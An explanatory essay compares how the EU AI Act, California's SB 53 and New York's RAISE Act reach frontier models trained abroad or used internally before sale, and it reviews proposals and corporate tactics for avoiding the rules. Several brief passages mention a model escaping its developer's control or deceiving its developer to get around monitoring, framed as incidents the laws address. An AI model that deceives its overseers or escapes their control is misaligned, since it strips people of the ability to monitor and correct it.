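Current AI safety rules mostly reach a model trained abroad once its developer sells access to it, but their coverage before that is patchy. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models sold in Europe, so a developer that sells there can't escape it by training elsewhere. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover some of what a company does before any sale, but they mainly require plans and reports. None of the three laws requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it trains a frontier model or starts using one internally.

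### What brings a model under each law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system adds the other parts that make it usable, such as a user interface. According to *Article 2* of the Act, the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, apply to anyone who places one on the EU market, wherever they are based. The rules for systems also cover users based in the EU and foreign companies whose systems produce output used there.

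The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time, whether through an app, a download or a cloud service. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

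California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it doesn't mention location (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. American courts generally presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct entirely outside the state, so California would probably need some connection to the developer, such as a head office, staff or customers. That connection is easy to show for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco, but it could be harder to show if a developer moved away.

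New York uses the same thresholds but adds a territorial test. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the RAISE Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Irrelevant | Not mentioned | Counts if any of the development is in New York |
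| Place of sale | The main trigger | Not mentioned, but release to outsiders adds duties | Counts if in New York |
| Place of use | Counts for some internal uses that affect the EU | Not mentioned | Counts if in New York |
| Developer's seat | Irrelevant, but foreign developers need an EU representative | Not mentioned, but probably matters in court | Irrelevant |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

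The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the milder successor to SB 1047, in September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

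The EU can fine a model's provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. New York can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. F in the decision rule is therefore large in the EU and very small in the two states.

### A model trained in the Gulf

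Suppose a large developer based in San Francisco starts training a model in a Gulf data centre in January 2027, using 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. The developer finishes training in the spring, uses the model internally for six months, and then sells access in Europe and California. It has no staff in Europe or New York.

SB 53 applies from the start of training. The developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The law doesn't exempt data centres abroad. But it also gives California no power to inspect a data centre, even one in the state, so officials would depend on the company's own reports and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects. The RAISE Act doesn't apply, because nothing at this stage happens in New York.

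The AI Act is harder to apply at this stage. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ calculations, which can happen before training ends. The Commission also considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. But the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes research and development before release as outside the Act.

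A developer that already plans to sell in Europe should notify the Commission early, while one that hasn't decided has a reasonable argument for waiting. The Commission had promised to clarify what providers must do during development, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the Commission's guidelines.

While the developer uses the model only internally, SB 53 requires it to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Summaries are due every three months by default, which would mean two before the sale. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It doesn't have to publish a report on the model until outsiders get access, so the public may not know the model exists. The RAISE Act still doesn't apply. The AI Act probably requires nothing either, if everyone using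 the model is in California and none of its output goes to Europe.

**Sale.** The AI Act applies in full once the developer sells access to the model in Europe, regardless of the Gulf location. Before doing so, the developer must appoint a representative there. It also needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, in addition to the measures against systemic risk. In California, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If it also sells to New Yorkers, it must file a disclosure statement with the state and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

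If the company in the example had a research team in Manhattan working on the model, the RAISE Act would apply during training. Moving only the training abroad would not reduce the company's obligations under SB 53. If it also moved its head office and all its staff to the Gulf, California would have little power over it until the sale.

### The months before a sale

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the safety organisation Apollo Research. During such a period, a spy could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could escape its developer's control. A rule triggered by sale might not apply until the period is over, much as the FDA may learn of a foreign drug trial only after it has ended.

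The most capable models are often internal, and companies increasingly use them to build their successors. OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and said that month that it had succeeded. A model that is never sold could therefore have large effects, good or bad.

The American laws cover this period better than the AI Act does, but their incident rules have a serious gap. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model and hurt nobody, neither law would require the developer to report it as an incident. Both laws do require a report if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

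Neither law covers models trained with less than 10²⁶ calculations either, however capable they are. A developer that finds more efficient training methods could stay below the threshold without moving abroad. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

The Act never mentions internal deployment by name. Pistillo finds four possible ways to bring it under Article 2, depending on whether a developer:

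- puts a system into service "for own use in the Union"
- places a system on the EU market, which could include using it in the developer's own business there
- has staff in the EU who use the system, which could make the company a "deployer"
- runs the system abroad but sends its output to staff in the EU, who then use it.

The main objection is that these routes work best for systems, while the Act regulates general-purpose models only once they are on the market. Pistillo answers by citing Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A developer that gives its staff an internal coding agent has probably done this.

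But the same recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That sentence may override the exemption, or it may only mean that such models get no special leniency once the Act covers them. The first reading fits the word "always" better and avoids the odd result of regulating weak internal systems while exempting the most powerful ones. Still, although a recital can help a court interpret the Act, it can't create a duty that the articles leave out.

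The Act also exempts models and systems made solely for scientific research. Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow and compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats small, controlled laboratory experiments more leniently than research aimed at products. On that reading, a model trained to study deception would be exempt, but one that helps build a company's next commercial model would not.

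The European Commission accepts part of the broader view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to Freshfields, the guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer might meet that test if its unreleased model writes much of the code for a chatbot already on sale in Europe. The Commission will use the guidelines to enforce the AI Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

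Pistillo makes a good case that the Act covers some internal use, but it still applies only if there is a connection to the EU. The developer in the Gulf example could probably avoid the Act for six months by keeping the model and its output out of Europe.

### Proposals to close the gap

In September 2026 California's Governor Newsom set up a working group to recommend within two months how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. In response, Anthropic proposed in October that independent evaluators report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to block a dangerous model. The court order could stop the developer from releasing the model, using it internally or working on it further, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models*.

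Anthropic also wants public risk reports at least every six months and outside auditors working inside the leading companies, which would pay for them through a state-run fund. OpenAI supports such auditors and controls for shutting models down, but it didn't support court orders to block risky models.

Court orders would close much more of the gap than extra reports would, since they could apply before a sale. They could also cover a model in the Gulf, because a Californian court can order a San Francisco company to stop running it and punish the company if it refuses. But the court would need evidence of the danger. Auditors with access to the company's systems could provide it, though they would need access to the foreign data centre too. Court orders would also be much less effective against a company that had left California altogether.

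Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by the United Nations University, proposes "governance passports", which are auditable records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model. Countries would require them for market access and recognise each other's safety standards. Like the EU's carbon border charge, this would regulate how a company makes its product through rules on selling it. It would encourage developers to behave well during training if they expect to sell the model, but wouldn't affect those that keep it to themselves.

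The EU could act without new legislation by stating in its guidelines that internal use of a model with systemic risk counts as placing it on the market. That would help in the case of developers with European staff. To cover a model used only in California or Abu Dhabi, the EU would probably have to amend the Act, and perhaps require companies to show that they had managed internal risks before they could sell any later model in Europe.

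### Using borders to get around the AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for ways companies could obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. They call this "avoision", and their taxonomy of it has three tiers. A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption such as the one for research, or accept that the Act applies but aim for a more lightly regulated category. The tactics that depend on borders are mostly in the first tier:

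- **A human in between.** The AI system runs abroad and advises a person abroad, whose decision then affects someone in the EU. The company argues that Europeans received a human decision and not the output of an AI system.
- **Ordinary software in between.** AI models abroad label the speech, images and sounds in a video. Conventional software, also abroad, combines these labels into one, and only that final label reaches Europe.
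- **Servers abroad.** The company runs its computations outside the EU and argues that it isn't using AI there.
- **Training abroad.** Providers of general-purpose models need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers copying done for training outside the EU.

Recital 22 of the EU AI Act says that, to prevent circumvention, the Act should cover foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU. A court could cite it against a company that passes a foreign system's output through a person who approves whatever the system suggests, though the argument would be harder to make if that person exercised real judgement. Similarly, Recital 106 says that any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the model was trained.

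Moving servers is probably the weakest tactic, because the Act already reaches foreign systems through their output. Google also relied on server location in a lawsuit over Illinois's biometric privacy law, arguing that its conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois internet addresses.

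Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies using such tactics against the AI Act, so they relied partly on examples from other fields. They cite an estimate that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems. That might tempt a small company to avoid the rules, but it is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A frontier developer has more reason to worry about rules that delay a release or expose its trade secrets.

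A developer can also keep its model off the European market by contract. According to PPC Land, a company that supplies a model to others remains responsible for it under the Act unless the company explicitly excludes distribution in the EU. If a customer builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe anyway, the Commission treats that customer as the model's provider. The customer may know little about how the developer trained the model, so it could struggle to meet a provider's duties.

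### Products withheld from strict markets

Companies have also responded to European rules by releasing products late or not at all. Lancieri and colleagues mention Meta and Apple, which have both delayed or avoided AI launches in Europe and blamed legal uncertainty. These are some of the clearest cases:

| Date | Product | What happened in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | Apple blamed EU competition law for a delay, then released it on European iPhones in spring 2025 |
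| September 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.2 models that handle images | Meta's licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's video generator Sora | OpenAI launched it elsewhere first and brought it to the EU in February 2025 |
| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 models | Meta's licence again excluded EU-based developers |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT Health | OpenAI left the EU out of the initial launch |

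For most of these decisions, the companies mainly cited reasons other than the AI Act. Apple's dispute was about competition law, and Meta complained mainly about privacy rules. Several of the delays lasted less than a year, which suggests that the companies wanted European customers and needed time or a legal compromise.

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can show that it does in other ways.

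Withholding a chatbot from Europe can protect Europeans from its bad advice, though they also lose any benefit it would have brought them. Withholding a model that could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon protects them much less, because the attacker may be outside Europe. If the developer has published the weights, a licence that excludes Europeans won't stop criminals in Europe from using the model.

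### Would stricter rules drive development away?

Governments and AI companies often warn that strict regulation will make a country lose its lead. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A month later, OpenAI warned the American government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Both were mainly arguing that rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up, which could happen even if no company moved. Marwala warns more directly that developers might move to countries with fewer restrictions, but gives no example of one that has.

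Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win this race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that the policy depends on three false assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

Abiri's best evidence is that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. The best Chinese models are still only a few months behind. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that drops its safeguards gains little lasting advantage and still faces the risks. But this argument is weaker than it looks, because a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI starts to speed up its own development.

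On innovation, Abiri argues that good rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. It is plausible that good rules reduce uncertainty, and research on environmental rules also tends to find small effects on competitiveness. But American start-ups raise much more venture capital than European ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about investment, although regulation is only one of many possible reasons for the difference.

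Abiri's third argument is that deregulation makes every country less safe by making cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely. Swire described the same prisoner's dilemma for pollution, but the potential harm from AI is larger. Abiri's argument supports common rules more strongly than it supports strict rules in one country, because a country that acts alone still faces risks created elsewhere.

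*AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025), a longer article with the same co-authors, describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. If countries tolerate each other's different rules, companies can exploit the gaps between them. If each country extends its own rules abroad or shuts out products that don't comply, companies have to build separate versions for different markets, which raises costs and slows the spread of new technology. International agreement could ease both problems, but it is hard to reach when governments see AI as a matter of national security.

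Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to insist on their own rules for matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where they gain economically. They also think the EU is unlikely to set a worldwide standard soon, partly because companies have shown that they will delay European launches.

Under the current EU rules, a developer like the one in the Gulf example could use a dangerous model abroad for months without answering to EU regulators. The EU could require proof that training and internal use were safe before any sale, but more companies might then withhold their products from Europe. The requirement is probably still worthwhile for the most dangerous models, as long as it applies only to the few developers that could cause a catastrophe. It would not affect a developer willing to give up European customers.
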